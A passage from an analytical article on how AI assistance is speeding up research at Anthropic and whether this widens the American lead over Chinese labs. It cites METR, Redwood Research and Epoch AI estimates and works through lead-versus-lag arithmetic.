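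These figures measure who does the work, not how fast it goes. Anthropic also used AI to rate the AI's contribution, and the industry has no standard method, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. METR, which examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October, provides a better measure. According to Globaia, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly from helping human researchers.

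When staff work faster, overall progress speeds up by less, because experiments still need chips and time. Anthropic estimated in the spring that doubling its overall rate of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was very sceptical of this estimate, and in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* it guessed that staff working five times as fast would be enough.

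The lead could widen if AI speeds up the leader's research but not the follower's. In the example with k = 7 and r = 10, if the leader's algorithms start improving fourfold a year instead of twofold, its r rises to 20 while the follower's stays at 10. After three years, the leader has 56 times the follower's effective compute instead of seven times, and the lag has grown from 10 months to 16. If the follower speeds up equally, the lag falls to about eight months.

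Leaders can use the best model months before anyone else and run more copies of it. Epoch AI thinks these advantages could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gives a better than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its own code* reports that in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, only compute, which the United States has far more of than China, would limit the pace of progress.

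Followers can use AI in their research too. MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool to write its software, according to the American agencies, and open-weight models a few months behind the leaders can do much of the same work. Followers can also copy discoveries, whether made by people or by AI. And if AI makes research easier but experiments remain slow, the chip shortage that already limits everyone will also limit the leader's extra speed.

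A self-widening lead would take time to appear in the published lag, because a follower must first work through the levels the leader reached before speeding up. In the example, the lag would not change for the first ten months. The real lag is three to six months, so a speed-up at American laboratories in late 2025 or early 2026 should have begun to lengthen it by the summer or autumn. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, was about as close to the leaders as K3 had been in July. Either Chinese laboratories have also sped up, they are still copying fast enough to keep pace, or the American lead is growing in models that nobody outside the companies has seen.
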